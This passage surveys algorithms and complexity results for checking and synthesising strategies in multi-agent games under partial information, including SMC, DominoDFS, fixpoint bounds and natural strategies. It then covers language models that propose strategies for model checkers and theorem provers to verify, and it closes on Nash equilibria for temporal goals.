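The result for objective ability corrects a 2015 paper by Huang, Chen and Su, which classified ATL and ATL* on succinct descriptions as NEXP-complete. He and colleagues found errors in both halves of its proof. The proof of NEXP-hardness used a formula with a one-step goal, but the table shows that checking such formulas takes only polynomial space. The proof of membership in NEXP used an algorithm that switches repeatedly between "there is a choice" and "for every choice". A NEXP machine can guess only once before it checks, so this algorithm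 does not show that the problem is in NEXP.

Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 by showing that the logic problem 3-SAT does not need exponential time. All these completeness results still stand because their proofs do not assume the hypothesis.

In an older result that seems to contradict the table, partial information appears to make model checking easier. For systems that list each agent's local states separately, Bulling and colleagues report that ATL model checking is PSPACE-complete with partial information and memoryless strategies, but EXPTIME-complete with full information. The difference comes from the length of the strategies. Twenty agents with ten local states each can produce 10²⁰ global states. With full information, one agent's strategy needs an action for each global state,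 but if the agent sees only its own local state, the strategy needs only ten actions, one for each local state. In the descriptions that He and colleagues study, an agent's local state is itself a combination of Boolean variables, so even a uniform strategy can be exponentially long.

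## Searching for uniform strategies in practice

In theory, guess and check relies on a machine that always guesses right, but a real program has to try candidates in some order, and even a small model can have more of them than any computer could test. Practical tools skip candidates that cannot change the answer, try simple ones first, or compute bounds on the answer without searching through strategies. A positive answer usually comes with a strategy that the user can check. What a negative answer proves depends on which of these methods the tool used.

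### Building a strategy only where it is needed

The program that Pilecki and colleagues presented in 2014, SMC (Strategic Model Checker), builds each candidate one state at a time:

1. Start with a strategy that fixes no actions and a list that contains only the initial state.
2. Take a state off the list. If some coalition members have no action there yet, choose one for each of them and store the alternatives for later.
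3. Add to the list every new state that the system can now reach in one step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty. Then trim the model with the strategy and run the CTL check for a given strategy.
5. If the check succeeds, return the strategy. Otherwise, go back to a stored alternative. If none are left, report that there is no strategy.

When the program chooses an agent's action in one state, it assigns the same action to every state that looks the same to that agent, so a newly reached state may already have an action. Sharing actions in this way keeps every candidate strategy uniform.

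Suppose robot 1 sees the whole state and must keep the carriage away from position 1, starting from q0. The program tries "wait" before "push". It first chooses "wait" in q0, which makes q2 reachable, and then in q2, which makes q1 reachable. The check fails whether robot 1 waits or pushes in q1, so the program goes back and tries "push" in q2. This makes q1 unreachable, so the strategy is complete, and it passes the check as the third candidate.

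Pilecki and colleagues call a strategy proper if it gives actions for exactly the states that can occur when the coalition follows it. Robot 1 has eight memoryless strategies but only six proper ones from q0. For example, the two winning strategies count as one because they differ only in q1, which the carriage never reaches. The reduction is far greater in larger models. Searching through all proper strategies is still sound and complete, because the merged strategies have the same outcome set.

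SMC can also check a strategy before it is complete. The trimmed model then keeps the coalition's undecided choices as well as its opponents' choices. If the goal holds on every remaining path, it holds however the coalition completes the strategy. Pilecki and colleagues give the example of a checkers player who wants to lose a piece. One move that forces the opponent to capture is enough, while a complete strategy might need a thousand entries or more.

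### Following a single path

Often there are too many strategies even when only the proper ones are considered. SMC therefore has a faster mode that follows only one successor of each state. The resulting strategy is path-based, meaning it fixes the coalition's actions only along a single path.

This search is sound, since a path-based strategy that passes the check works whatever the coalition does off the path, but it is not complete. Suppose the robber at the vault can now see the code. The winning strategy is to enter 0 if the code is 0 and 1 if it is 1. A path-based strategy can fix the action for only one of these cases. In the other, the trimmed model still allows the robber to enter the wrong digit, so the check fails. SMC would try every path-based strategy and find none that passes, although a winning strategy exists. A negative result in this mode therefore does not show that the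 coalition lacks a winning strategy.

### The Castles experiment

Pilecki and colleagues tested SMC on a game they designed, in which workers fight over three castles with three health points each. At every step, a worker can attack another castle, defend its own or do nothing. A castle loses one point for each attacker beyond the number of defenders. No worker can defend twice in a row, and workers whose castle has fallen can only do nothing. Each worker sees which castles have fallen and whether it can currently defend, but not how many points the castles have left.

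The workers of castles 1 and 2 aim to defeat castle 3. With one worker per castle, they can do this by both attacking it at every step. Castle 3 loses two points when its worker does not defend and one when it does, so it falls after two steps.

Finding such a strategy by brute force would take a long time. While its castle stands, a worker can distinguish eight situations. It has four actions in the four situations where it can defend, and three in the other four. One worker thus has 4⁴ · 3⁴ = 20,736 uniform strategies, and two workers together have about 4.3 × 10⁸.

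| Workers per castle | Uniform strategies | Proper path-based strategies | Strategies tested | Time, path-based search | Time, full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 4.3 × 10⁸ | 283 | 1 | 0.13 s | 0.77 s |
| 1, 1, 2 | 4.3 × 10⁸ | 229 | 4 | 6.7 s | 13.6 s |
| 2, 1, 2 | 8.9 × 10¹² | 3,507 | 3 | 4.5 s | 72.4 s |
| 2, 2, 2 | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 4.4 × 10⁵ | 1 | 3.4 s | 261.7 s |
| 3, 2, 2 | 3.8 × 10²¹ | Not calculated | 3 | 255.5 s | Over 10 minutes |

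The path-based search never tested more than four strategies here, although a run with an easier goal and a more restricted kind of strategy needed twelve attempts. The numbers are low partly because simple strategies work in this game. They are little evidence of how the search would perform on models where winning strategies are rare.

In the largest instance, the program generated candidates in 27.0 seconds. The three checks took almost all the remaining time, about 76 seconds each. Seven workers can have up to 4⁷ = 16,384 joint actions in one state, and a path-based strategy leaves many of them in the trimmed model. The total time therefore depends on the number of checks as well as the size of the model, which is why six workers took less time than four.

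Pilecki and colleagues also ran an experimental version of MCMAS, an established model checker for multi-agent systems. With three workers, MCMAS tested about 20,000 strategies in 72 seconds, while SMC tested only one and took 0.1 seconds. With four workers, they stopped MCMAS after two hours, when it had tested more than two million strategies. SMC again succeeded with the first strategy it tested.

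SMC looks for objective ability and MCMAS for subjective ability, so MCMAS accepts only strategies that work from every state the coalition considers possible at the start. This stricter condition can rule out strategies that SMC would accept. The coalition initially considers 162 states possible with three workers and 324 with four.

This difference matters most for negative answers. In another test, two workers had to bring down all three castles, which Pilecki and colleagues say is impossible. With three workers in the game, SMC tried all 283 path-based strategies and returned "no" in 5.4 seconds, while MCMAS took 78 seconds. Neither result by itself proves that the workers lack the objective ability, because SMC's search was incomplete and MCMAS's answer does not rule out a strategy that works only from the actual initial state.

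Even with these shortcuts, the search was slow under partial information. When the workers could see everything, the standard version of MCMAS solved the largest instance in 2.0 seconds.

### Discarding dominated choices

SMC treats all untried actions alike. Kurpiewski, Knapik and Jamroga (2019), in *On Domination and Control in Strategic Ability*, compare them first and discard the worse ones. They consider partial strategies, which cover only some of the states. The inputs of a partial strategy are the states where it takes over, and its outputs are the states where it hands over control. One partial strategy dominates another if both have the same inputs and, from each input, the first one's outputs are a subset of the second's.

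In one of their examples, an agent has to choose the same action, B or C, in two states that look alike. B always leads to a state where the goal is met. C can lead there too, but from one of the two states it can also lead to a state q5. B therefore dominates C, so the program does not need to check whether the goal is met in q5.

Kurpiewski and colleagues build this comparison into a depth-first search called DominoDFS. Kurpiewski (2025), in *E-voting, Card Games, and Drone Teams*, gives the pseudocode. For the goal "reach p", it works as follows:

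1. Find a state that the current strategy can lead to, where p is false and the strategy has no action yet. If there is none, return the strategy.
2. List the coalition's actions in this state. Remove those that another action dominates and those that could create a cycle.
3. Add one of the remaining actions to the strategy and return to step 1. If this fails, try the next action. If they all fail, go back to an earlier state.

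A strategy built in this way needs no final CTL check. It has no cycles, so every path eventually leaves the states it covers, and p is true wherever a path can leave.

Kurpiewski and colleagues prove that if a complete strategy wins, any complete strategy that dominates it also wins. But the search compares actions while the strategy is still incomplete. Suppose states a and b look alike, and the search has reached only a. From a, action 1 leads to c, and action 2 leads either to c or straight to the goal. Action 1 dominates action 2, so the program discards action 2. If c then leads to b, where only action 2 reaches the goal, the program has discarded the only winning strategy. With the pseudocode as written, a failed search therefore does not prove that no winning strategy exists.

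Kurpiewski tested DominoDFS on Castles with a limit of four hours:

| Workers per castle | DominoDFS | SMC | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.3 s | 63 s | 65 s |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.5 s | 3.1 minutes | 3.6 hours |
| 2, 2, 1 | 25 s | 82 minutes | Over 4 hours |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2.7 minutes | Over 4 hours | Over 4 hours |
| 3, 2, 2 | 45 minutes | Over 4 hours | Over 4 hours |
| 3, 3, 2 | Over 4 hours | Over 4 hours | Over 4 hours |

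The times for SMC are hard to reconcile with those from 2014, when its path-based search solved the instance with two workers per castle in 3.4 seconds and its full search did so in under five minutes. This may be because Kurpiewski used a later version. *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2023) describes SMC as a prototype that calls MCMAS, whereas the original did its own checks. Going by the 2014 times, the path-based search was faster than DominoDFS on the two largest instances that DominoDFS solved. The table is better evidence of DominoDFS's advantage over MCMAS than over SMC.

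DominoDFS is part of the tool STV (StraTegic Verifier), which Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Knapik introduced in *STV* (2019) together with the approximation method described below. Later versions have added other kinds of search. *STV+FLY* (Kurpiewski, Kamiński and Jamroga, 2024) synthesises strategies on the fly, without building the whole model first, and *NatSTV* (2025) searches for strategies that consist of a few short rules. Penczek, Petrucci and Sidoruk (2026) built IMITATOR4AMAS, the first tool to synthesise memoryless strategies under partial information for systems with real-time constraints.

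### Bounding the answer from above and below

Sometimes a program can settle the question without searching through the coalition's strategies. Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski (2017), in *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information*, replace it with two questions that are often easier:

- For the upper bound, could the coalition achieve the goal if its members saw the whole state? If not, it cannot achieve the goal with partial information either.
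- For the lower bound, can the coalition achieve the goal with a strategy that a program can build group by group? If so, it has a uniform strategy.

A "no" to the upper question or a "yes" to the lower one is also the answer to the original question. If the upper answer is "yes" and the lower answer is "no", the result is inconclusive. Both bounds concern subjective ability.

The program computes the upper bound with the loops for full information. For the lower bound, it uses similar loops that add states in whole groups. For a single agent, a group consists of all states that look alike to that agent. For a coalition, two states are linked if they look alike to at least one member, and a group consists of all states connected through such links.

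To find the states from which coalition A can reach p, the program starts with the set W of states in which every member knows that p is true. It then adds a group of states if A has a uniform strategy that leads from every state in the group into W, possibly after several steps inside the group. It repeats this until it finds no more groups to add. No member can confuse a state in one group with a state in another, so the actions chosen for different groups are guaranteed not to conflict, which is not the case in the ordinary loop.

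For "always p", the program starts with all groups in which p is true everywhere. It then removes any group from which the coalition cannot be sure of staying in the remaining ones. (As printed, the definition also accepts a path with no steps, which would make this bound true wherever the loop starts. The proof requires at least one step.)

The carriage example shows how the bounds can differ. The robots start in q0, and robot 1 again sees only the floor's colour, while robot 2 sees only its texture.

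| Coalition and goal | Upper bound | Lower bound | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1, F pos1 | No | No | No |
| Robot 1, G ¬pos1 | Yes | No | No |
| Robots 1 and 2, F pos0 | Yes | No | Yes |

Robot 1 could keep the carriage away from position 1 if it saw the whole state, so the upper bound is "yes" for G ¬pos1, even though no uniform strategy works. The two robots have a uniform strategy that brings the carriage to position 0 from anywhere in one step. The lower bound does not detect it because neither robot can tell that the carriage has arrived, since robot 1 confuses position 0 with position 2 and robot 2 confuses it with position 1. The set W is therefore empty at the start and stays empty.

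More generally, the lower bound can be "yes" only if the coalition has a strategy that works from every state its members consider possible at each step. Castles does not meet this condition, as Jamroga and colleagues point out. The workers do not remember their own earlier actions, so even one step before victory they consider states possible that their strategy could never have produced. Jamroga and colleagues also argue that such forgetful agents are unrealistic.

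For a single agent, a program can compute both bounds in time linear in the size of the model and the formula. For a coalition, it still has to search for a uniform strategy within each group. Searching group by group saves little time if one group contains most of the model, as it does for the two robots.

Kurpiewski notes that both bounds also hold for goals of a coalition with perfect recall. Such a coalition can still use any memoryless strategy, and memory does not help a coalition with full information achieve plain ATL goals. So when the bounds agree, they give the answer for an instance of a problem that is undecidable in general.

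Jamroga and colleagues tested the method on the last tricks of a bridge game, where the declarer does not see the opponents' hands. The bounds agreed for every deal. With two cards per player, checking a single deal exactly with MCMAS took 2.4 hours, while computing the bounds took a few milliseconds. Kurpiewski's later, optimised version generated and solved a model with 70 million states in about 75 minutes.

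In a harder version of the task, the declarer does not notice the opponents' cards until the end of each trick. In Kurpiewski's tests of this version, the bounds agreed in 80 percent of deals with three cards per player. With a simpler lower bound that does not allow several steps inside a group, the bounds agreed in only 35 percent.

The method works well for bridge because the players remember which cards have been played. It works much less well for other models. Jamroga and Kurpiewski computed both bounds for random models. With 100 states, the bounds matched in 20 percent of cases if few states looked alike and in none if many did. With 1,000 states, they never matched. Kurpiewski recommends computing the bounds first and using DominoDFS if they differ.

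### Repairing a strategy that wins with full information

If these methods fail, the user gets no strategy at all. Jamroga and Kurpiewski therefore look for "pretty good" strategies, which may fall short of the goal. They start with a strategy that wins with full information and try to make it uniform:

1. Use the loop for "reach p" to compute a strategy that wins with full information. If there is none, stop, because no uniform strategy can win either.
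2. List the conflicts, which are pairs of reachable states that look alike but have different actions.
3. In each group of states that look alike, look for actions that remove conflicts without making new states reachable. Then look for actions that make fewer states reachable without adding conflicts.
4. Repeat step 3 until there is nothing left to improve or the time runs out. Return the strategy and check whether it is uniform.

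For the robber who cannot see the code, the initial strategy is to enter the correct digit. It has one conflict, because it requires different digits in two states that the robber cannot tell apart. Entering 0 in both states would remove the conflict but could make the attempt fail, so the program keeps the initial strategy, which wins on every path but which the robber cannot carry out.

A result without conflicts may no longer win. Suppose an agent can walk through a door to its goal or wait outside forever. Waiting makes fewer states reachable and causes no conflicts, so by the printed definitions it counts as an improvement. Jamroga and Kurpiewski call a uniform result "ideal", but their procedure does not check whether it still reaches the goal. A user can find out with the usual check of a given strategy, and if the strategy passes, it is a witness strategy.

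The experiments tested the method on random models and on a model of a drone that measures air pollution and has unreliable positioning. Each method had about 90 seconds, and models in which the agent could not win even with full information were left out. Some random models had small groups of states that look alike to the agent, with at most log₂ n of the n states in a group. Others had large groups, with up to a tenth of the states in each.

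| Model | States | Repaired strategy is uniform | DominoDFS finds a strategy | Bounds agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, small groups | 10 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Random, small groups | 100 | 100% | Out of time | 20% |
| Random, small groups | 1,000 | 100% | Out of time | 0% |
| Random, large groups | 100 | 10% | Out of time | 0% |
| Random, large groups | 1,000 | 10% | Out of time | 0% |
| Drone, 5 places | 330 | 60% | 90% | 0% |
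| Drone, 10 places | 10,648 | 60% | Out of time | 0% |

Each row covers ten models. The repair works best when few states look alike, since there are then few conflicts to remove. A search through uniform strategies instead benefits from large groups of states that look alike, because each group needs only one action and there are fewer strategies to try. Jamroga and Kurpiewski therefore see the two approaches as complementary. The percentages for the repaired strategies count uniform strategies whether or not they win, so they are not success rates.

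If conflicts remain, the agent has to choose one action for each group. The strategy may then win on some paths and fail on others. For example, the robber who decides to enter 0 opens the vault only if the guard has chosen 0. A model checker will reject this strategy for the goal "the vault opens" but accept it for the goal "if the code is 0, the vault opens". This conditional guarantee holds on every path, and the user can judge whether the condition is likely to be met. The model gives no probability for the condition because it does not specify how the guard chooses the code.

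## Language models that propose strategies for a model checker to judge

The strategies so far have been tables with one action for each state, or for each group of states that look alike. Few people could follow a table with thousands of entries. In *Natural Strategic Ability*, Jamroga, Malvone and Murano (2019) therefore consider only strategies that can be written as a few short rules. A program can check one list of rules quickly, but there are usually far too many lists to check them all. Researchers have started using language models to guess which lists are worth checking.

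### Strategies as short lists of rules

A natural strategy for an agent is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The conditions are Boolean formulas over the atomic propositions. In each state, the agent takes the action of the first rule whose condition is true. The last condition is ⊤, which is true in every state, so some rule always applies.

With full information, robot 1 can keep the carriage away from position 1 by following this list:

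1. pos0 → wait
2. ⊤ → push

The size of a natural strategy is the total number of symbols in its conditions, not counting parentheses. This one has size 2. For a coalition, we add up the sizes of the members' lists.

The logic NatATL adds a size limit to the double brackets of ATL. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^≤k φ means that coalition A has a natural strategy of size at most k that enforces φ. The other agents may still act in any way. For the carriage in q0, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩^≤2 G ¬pos1 is true. With a limit of 1 it is false, because the only lists of that size are "always wait" and "always push".

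Jamroga and colleagues also model a ticket machine whose customer has to select a ticket and then pay for it. This list of size 5 works:

1. paid → do nothing
2. ticket → do nothing
3. error → do nothing
4. selected → pay
5. ⊤ → select

They first write the same behavior as three rules, one of which has the condition "no ticket, nothing selected, nothing paid and no error". Written in symbols, that condition has size 11, and the whole list has size 13. No list of size 4 works, because the customer cannot select anything after paying, after receiving the ticket or in the error state, and the list has to mention all three cases as well as "selected" and ⊤.

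A railway company would want k to be small here, since most passengers could not follow a complicated plan. But the designer of a voting system would want even the simplest way to sell a vote to need a large k, so that few voters would manage it.

Rules can refer only to propositions, so they can't distinguish two states with the same label, even when the agents see the whole state. Suppose the robber can see the vault's code, but the model labels both vault states "inside". A table can prescribe 0 in one state and 1 in the other, so the ATL formula for opening the vault is true. Every list of rules prescribes the same action in both states, so the NatATL formula is false for every k.

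### Why a program cannot try every list

To bound the number of candidates, let |Prop| be the number of propositions, |Bool| the number of Boolean connectives and |Act| the number of actions. There are at most about (|Prop| + |Bool|)^k conditions of length k, and each can go with any action. A list has at most k rules, because every condition has at least one symbol. Jamroga and colleagues conclude that the number of candidates is

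O((|Prop| + |Bool|)^(k²) · |Act|^k).

This bound is loose because the conditions together have only k symbols. For one agent, we can write all the conditions in a row and count the ways to cut the row into rules, which gives at most (2 · (|Prop| + |Bool|) · |Act|)^k lists of size k. The ticket machine has four propositions and four customer actions, and three connectives are enough.

| k | Value of the published formula | Value of the tighter formula |
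|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 5.5 × 10⁸ |
| 10 | 3.4 × 10⁹⁰ | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ |

Even the smaller numbers grow exponentially with k, but checking a single list takes linear time, as does checking any other memoryless strategy.

If k is fixed, trying every list of rules takes polynomial time in the size of the model. If k is part of the input, the problem is NP-complete for formulas with one coalition operator and Δ₂ᴾ-complete for all of NatATL. The hardness proof adapts the game with clauses and variables from the proof for uniform strategies. All states for the variable x now have the same label, so a list of rules must give x the same value in each of them. With full information, finding a simple strategy is therefore harder than finding an arbitrary one. Jamroga, Malvone and Murano (2019) report in *Natural Strategic Ability under Imperfect Information* that partial information usually does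 not increase the complexity further.

In *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability*, Aruta, Malvone and Murano (2024) describe the first model checker for NatATL, an extension of the tool VITAMIN. It tries short lists before long ones and stops at the first that passes. If none passes, it has to go through every list up to size k. The tool can avoid some of these searches by first running the fast ATL algorithm, because a coalition that has no strategy at all has no natural one either. Even so, Aruta and colleagues recommend keeping k at 10 or below for a single agent, and lower for larger coalitions.

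### The language model proposes and VITAMIN decides

In June 2026, Aruta and colleagues replaced the search with guesses from Qwen3-32B, a language model with openly available weights. Their program works as follows:

1. It gives the language model a description of the game, the coalition, the limit k and the goal, and requests a list of rules for each coalition member.
2. It rejects answers that are not in the right format, for example because they mention an unknown action or lack a final rule with the condition ⊤.
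3. VITAMIN checks that the strategy is small enough, that its actions are available and that the goal holds on every path.
4. If the strategy passes, the program returns it. If it fails but the ATL check says that some strategy exists, the program turns VITAMIN's diagnosis into a message and requests another attempt.

The program also requests another attempt if the language model proposes no valid strategy even though the ATL check returns yes. The language model gets at most three attempts in total.

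Rewriting the games from JSON, a standard data format, into more compact text raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. An older model, Qwen2.5, often failed to produce valid output even after further training on the task.

To test the program, Aruta and colleagues built a dataset of 4,211 games with NatATL formulas. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro suggested application areas, such as robotics and traffic management. Five experts chose from these and built the first games by hand. The researchers then made variants by renaming agents, changing the limit k, redirecting transitions or adding an agent that interferes. They added more variants of underrepresented cases, including solvable ones, so that no single kind of outcome would dominate.

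### What the 92 percent measures

Aruta and colleagues report 41 false positives and 72 false negatives in 1,411 instances, which leaves 1,298 correct outcomes, or 92 percent. They excluded 51 further instances in which the language model's output was cut off at the limit of 8,192 tokens. Counting those as failures would lower the figure to 89 percent.

The paper describes the dataset as containing strategies that experts validated, but the fields it lists for each instance include neither a strategy nor a correct answer. The program assigns the labels itself, as follows.

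| Language model | ATL check | VITAMIN | Label | What we then know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes a strategy | Not needed | Accepts it | True positive | The strategy works |
| Proposes nothing valid | No | Not used | True negative | No strategy of any size exists |
| Proposes nothing valid, even when prompted again | Yes | Not used | False negative | Some strategy exists, but perhaps no small one |
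| Proposes a strategy | No | Rejects it | False positive | No strategy of any size exists |
| Proposes a strategy | Yes | Rejects it, and the next one too | False positive | These proposals fail |

The true positives and true negatives are reliable. A "false negative" may be mislabeled, because the ATL check cannot show that a small strategy exists. For the robber who can see the code, proposing nothing would be correct, but the program would count it as an error. If all 72 false negatives were correct responses like this one, the accuracy would be 97 percent.

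The ATL check settles the true negatives without the language model, so a program that never proposed a strategy would get them all right. The 92 percent therefore depends on how many unsolvable games the dataset contains, which was partly a design choice. It is not the share of solvable games for which the language model found a strategy.

If the language model proposes nothing and the ATL check returns yes, or if VITAMIN rejects every proposal, the user still doesn't know whether a natural strategy of size k exists. To show that none exists, a program would have to rule out all the lists up to size k.

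### A comparison without matching tasks

Aruta and colleagues also compare running times with those of NatSTV, the version of STV for natural strategies.

| Tool | States | Agents in the coalition | Largest k | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NatSTV | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0.8 s |
| NatSTV | 8 | 2 | 8 | 12.4 s |
| NatSTV | 10 | 3 | 8 | 95.7 s |
| NatSTV | 12 | 3 | 10 | 312.5 s |
| NatSTV | 14 | 3 | 10 | Timeout |
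| Qwen3-32B and VITAMIN | 6 | 2 | 3 | 70 s |
| Qwen3-32B and VITAMIN | 10 | 2 | 5 | 80 s |
| Qwen3-32B and VITAMIN | 20 | 5 | 10 | 120 s |
| Qwen3-32B and VITAMIN | 50 | 11 | 100 | 200 s |

They conclude that their program largely avoids NatSTV's exponential growth. But the table never gives results for both tools at the same coalition size and limit, so it does not show how they would compare on the same game.

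A limit of 100 also does not make a game hard for a language model, because any list of up to 100 symbols counts, including one of size 5. Raising k can therefore only make it easier to propose an acceptable list. A high limit does mean more work for a program that has to rule out every list.

The tools solve different problems, too. NatSTV handles agents who see only their own local state, and it takes no limit k as input. It searches for any strategy, writes it as rules, shortens the rules and reports their size. The largest strategy in the tests in *NatSTV* was for someone trying to coerce four voters. NatSTV shortened it from 18,043 symbols to 1,831, and the synthesis took about 5.5 seconds. With six voters, the tool could not build the model within two hours. The number of states, rather than the size of the strategies, limited the tool in those tests.

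### Language models and symbolic tools on the same tasks

Better comparisons exist for reactive synthesis, where the task is to build a circuit that satisfies an LTL formula whatever inputs it receives. This is a game between the circuit and its environment. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) reports results on all 1,586 tasks from a 2025 competition for synthesis tools. A language model proposes a circuit, and a model checker tests it and returns any counterexample path as feedback.

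| System | Solved without feedback | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ltlsynt, the winner of the competition | 1,297 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |

This comparison uses the same tasks, though still on different hardware, and the language models perform better. Their results depend heavily on how long they may reason before they answer. GPT-5.5 solved only 123 tasks with its reasoning switched off.

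The symbolic tool did better in an earlier test. Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, used 433 of the competition tasks, all solvable. Given ten minutes per task, ltlsynt produced circuits for 396. With a medium reasoning setting, one attempt and no feedback, GPT-5 solved at most 229. *Natural Synthesis* lists this result as 229 out of 1,586, which makes GPT-5's success rate look much lower than it was.

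In this test, the model checker ran out of time on 42 of ltlsynt's circuits and 41 of GPT-5's proposals, so it neither certified nor refuted them.

In reactive synthesis, a language model can also answer that no circuit meets the specification, and give a certificate that proves it. The prompt in *Natural Synthesis* lets the model return either a circuit or a strategy for the environment that defeats every circuit. One of the two always exists, and the model checker can verify either. Of the 1,392 tasks that GPT-5.5 solved without feedback, 752 were ones where no circuit meets the specification.

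This does not work for the uncertain cases in NatATL. If the ATL check returns yes, the coalition has some winning strategy, so the opponents have no single counterstrategy that defeats everything the coalition might do. They may still be able to defeat every small strategy, but the usual check of a single counterstrategy cannot confirm that.

Another option is to keep the symbolic search and use the language model to guide it. *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance* (Egolf and Tripakis, 2026) does this for recursive programs. The language model's next-token probabilities guide the search, while symbolic methods discard partial programs that cannot be extended to a correct one. With a 32-billion-parameter model, this method solved 30 of 32 tasks, more than small language models or classical synthesis methods solved alone.

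### Games with continuous motion

*LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to systems with infinitely many states. A hybrid game combines discrete decisions with quantities that change continuously, such as the speed of a train. No program can list all its states, so the paper replaces the model checker with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that checks proofs step by step.

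In one of their five case studies, a forest department has to keep a prey population x and a predator population y above given minimums. The populations follow the equations

x′ = ax − bxy and y′ = dxy − gy,

where a, b, d and g are positive constants. From time to time, the department can add animals but not remove any. Its opponent decides how long it has to wait between these occasions and how often they occur.

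The department can win by adding g/d − x prey and a/b − y predators. This brings the populations to x = g/d and y = a/b, where x′ and y′ are both zero, so the populations stay the same however long the wait is. The plan works if neither population starts above these values and both values meet the required minimums.

To verify the case studies, GPT-5 writes a proof script and KeYmaera X runs it. If the proof fails, GPT-5 summarises what went wrong and tries again. The resulting script for the forest case study is 49 lines long. "Verification" here means proving that the department has some way to win, although the script also specifies how many animals to add.

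For synthesis, Kabra and colleagues remove some of the starting assumptions, so their program has to work out both the strategy and when it succeeds. It goes through the game backwards and attaches to each part a condition that must hold when play reaches it. Where the condition has no simple method of computation, GPT-5 guesses it, and KeYmaera X or another solver checks the guess. If the check fails, GPT-5 can attempt a more detailed proof or revise an earlier guess.

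| Method | Case studies verified | Case studies synthesised |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier automatic tools | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5 with part of the program switched off | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Full program | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

In the middle row, verification ran without the summaries, and synthesis ran without the detailed proofs and the choice of which guess to revise.

The exception in synthesis was evidently a coolant system for a nuclear power plant, the only case that used up the whole $10 budget. Its verification succeeded. A human expert had needed three days for that proof, while the program's two batches of runs took 47 and 40 minutes. Five case studies, which the researchers designed themselves, are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that the method can solve problems that the earlier tools could not solve.

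### Why the proposer does not have to be trustworthy

A checker's answer depends only on the model, strategy and goal it is given, not on whether the strategy came from an expert, a language model or a random number generator. A bad proposer wastes time and leaves solvable games unsolved, but it cannot make a failing strategy pass a correct check. Dorfman and Zwick rely on the same fact when they use an unreliable solver.

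The checker itself must be correct. A system that gets stuck has no infinite paths, so any goal holds on "all paths". Egolf and colleagues therefore used an option of their model checker that prevents language models from passing with circuits that stop. For natural strategies, VITAMIN must also reject rules with unavailable actions, because trimming the model with such a rule could leave a state without any transitions.

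In their 2024 paper, Aruta and colleagues compared VITAMIN's NatATL answers with its ATL answers in nearly a thousand runs and concluded that the new part works correctly. They expected the two to agree once k is large enough. But in the vault example the correct answers differ for every k, so this agreement is weaker evidence than they suggest.

The proposer's reliability also matters if it writes the goal. In one *Natural Synthesis* experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro translated 57 plain English descriptions into formulas, then built circuits to satisfy them. On average over three runs, 33.7 circuits satisfied Gemini's formulas, but only 25.7 of these also satisfied the formulas written by people. The other eight were certified for a goal that may not have been the intended one.

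Even a correct goal can leave out part of what the user wants. When Kabra and colleagues removed the planning step from their synthesis program, it produced verified strategies for three case studies, but one was not the kind of solution they had requested. They had made that request in plain English, outside the formula, so the theorem prover could not check it.

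## Agents with separate goals and random outcomes

So far, the coalition's strategy has had to succeed whatever the other agents did. That requirement suits hostile or unknown opponents, but it can be too strict when the other agents have their own goals.

*Computer aided synthesis* (Bruyère, 2017) illustrates the difference with a small game. Player 1 can end the game with outcome B or pass the move to player 2. Player 2 can end it with outcome C or pass the move back. If they pass forever, the outcome is A. Player 1 likes C best, then B, then A, while player 2 likes A best, then C, then B.

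If player 2 may do anything, player 1 can guarantee only B, by ending the game at once. But suppose player 1 passes the move once and plans to choose B if player 2 passes it back. Player 2 prefers C to B, so player 2 does best to choose C, which is player 1's favorite outcome.

### Nash equilibria for temporal goals

A strategy profile σ contains one strategy for every agent. If the strategies are deterministic, the profile produces a single path π(σ). Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, give each agent i an LTL goal γᵢ, and the agent cares only about whether the path meets that goal. The profile is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative strategy σ′ᵢ,

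if π(σ₋ᵢ, σ′ᵢ) ⊨ γᵢ, then π(σ) ⊨ γᵢ.

Here σ₋ᵢ denotes the other agents' strategies, which stay the same. In other words, no agent whose goal fails can make it succeed by changing only its own strategy. Such a change would be a profitable deviation, and only an agent whose goal fails can have one.

Suppose robot 1's goal is for the carriage to reach position 1 at some point, and robot 2's goal is for it to reach position 2. The carriage starts in q0, and both robots see everything. Neither robot can enforce its goal alone.

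| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Carriage | Who succeeds | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pushes | Always waits | Circles forever | Both | Yes |
| Always pushes | Always pushes | Stays in q0 | Neither | No |
| Pushes only in q0 | Always waits | Moves to q1 and stays | Robot 1 | Yes |
| Pushes only in q0 | Pushes only in q0 | Stays in q0 | Neither | Yes |

An equilibrium can therefore leave every agent unsatisfied. If both robots push only in q0, each blocks the other, and neither can improve its result by changing only its own strategy.

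### Checking a profile agent by agent

To check whether a given profile is an equilibrium, a program can

1. follow the path that the profile produces and find the agents whose goals fail;
2. for each of these agents, trim the model with the strategies of all the others;
3. search the trimmed model for a path that meets the agent's goal.

If the program finds such a path, the agent has a profitable deviation. If it finds none for any agent, the profile is an equilibrium.

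Suppose both robots always push. After trimming the model with robot 2's strategy, the program finds the path q0, q2, q1, on which robot 1 waits twice and reaches its goal. If robot 2 instead pushes only in q0, the carriage can move only between q0 and q2, so robot 1 has no profitable deviation. The same argument applies to robot 2 with the roles reversed.

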